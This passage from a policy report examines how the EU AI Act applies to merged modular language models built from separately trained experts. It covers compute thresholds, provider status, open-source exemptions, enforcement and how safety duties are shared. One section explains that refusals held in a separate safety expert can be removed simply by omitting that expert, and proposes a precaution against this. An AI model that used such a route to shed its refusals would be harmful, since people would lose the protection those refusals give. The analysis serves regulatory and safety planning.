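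Whether the owners become providers also depends on what the seed's publisher discloses. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the seed's compute, and the seed is not in the systemic-risk class, the limit becomes a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Each expert in the invented case took nine times that, so all twenty owners could become providers. An expert the size of FlexOlmo's would still be well below the limit.

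Becoming a provider this way is usually a modest burden because a modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the seed is already in the systemic-risk class, a modifier who becomes a provider takes on the full safety duties. None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

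### Keeping count across many contributors

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or learning that its model will cross it. A coordinator who plans twenty experts from the start could therefore have to notify the Commission before merging any of them. A coordinator who accepts experts as they arrive needs to keep a running total of their training compute to know when to notify.

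The European Commission accepts estimates of that total with an error of up to 30%, so if the reported figure were 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true one could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The estimate should include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the owner discarded, but not the compute used for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. Every owner would have to keep records in the same way. The guidelines on counting compute don't specify whether the total falls when an owner withdraws an expert.

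Regulators may find these figures hard to check. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about compute use. In the invented case, one total would depend on declarations from 21 organisations.

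On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before then, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine every expert in every joint project. CADE reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and plans to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

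### Open licences can conflict with owners' conditions

If an open-source model is not in the systemic-risk class, its provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If a hospital trains an expert model on its records, the summary could therefore have to describe those records, but it wouldn't have to include them.

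To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. This conflicts with FlexOlmo's option to offer an expert to universities but not to companies, because the European Commission doesn't accept research-only licences as open source. Charging commercial users in order to pay contributors would also end the exemption. A group might therefore have to choose between less paperwork and the terms that would persuade data owners to join.

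Keeping a model private doesn't always exempt it from the rules either. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Hospitals that use a merged model to treat patients could fit that description.

### Who answers for safety?

The legal provider may not be able to make every version of a merged model safe. Contributors can test their own experts, but some faults appear only after the merge, and a contributor can't check for these without access to the other experts. A coordinator can check for them, but people who download the experts may run any combination, and there are far too many combinations to test.

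Refusals are easier to weaken if they depend on a separate expert. BAR's safety expert greatly increased how often the merged model refused harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can leave that expert out. People can also train refusals out of an ordinary open-weight model, but omitting an expert takes no training. Someone short of memory could even weaken refusals unintentionally by loading only the anchor and the mathematics expert.

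Leaving out an expert uses no training compute, so the one-third criterion would never apply. The European Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, could still apply, although it is harder to measure.

One sensible precaution would be to teach refusals to the anchor, which is part of every version, and to use a separate safety expert only as an addition. The coordinator would then have to check that new experts don't weaken the anchor's behaviour, and improving the anchor's refusals later would require retraining every expert. This would mainly prevent refusals from being lost by accident, since someone determined to remove them could still do so with further training.

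### What could regulators ask of each party?

A seed's publisher could disclose the training compute, the results of safety tests and a hash of the official file. It could also supply tests for contributors to check whether their training has damaged the seed's refusals, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source licence. The publisher can't test experts that don't exist yet, and the European Commission accepts that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the new risks from very large modifications.

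The coordinator is the natural choice for duties that concern the whole model. It could track the total compute used, record where each expert came from, and test the merged model whenever an expert is added or removed. It could also publish a list of the smaller combinations it has tested, so that users with little memory have a safe option.

For models in the systemic-risk class, the EU's Code of Practice describes how a provider can organise this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities for the provider to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can give these jobs to its departments, but a consortium would have to agree which members do them and who pays. A project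 that relies on a few unpaid maintainers would struggle to meet the requirement for resources.

Providers can show compliance in other ways, but they have no formal standard to follow. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

A host that runs the merged model as a service has the most direct control over its use. It could keep the safety expert switched on, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty expert for all users at once. A site that only offers downloads can remove the file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Kryś and colleagues note that running even a downloaded model for many people takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres, so authorities could still intervene there.

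Contributors could report their compute, describe their data, share test results and help investigate incidents. Heavier duties might discourage the hospitals and small institutions that separate training is meant to include. The project could set out these tasks in a contract, along with who pays if an expert model causes harm. Contributors would still have to follow other laws, such as data protection law, because the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act.
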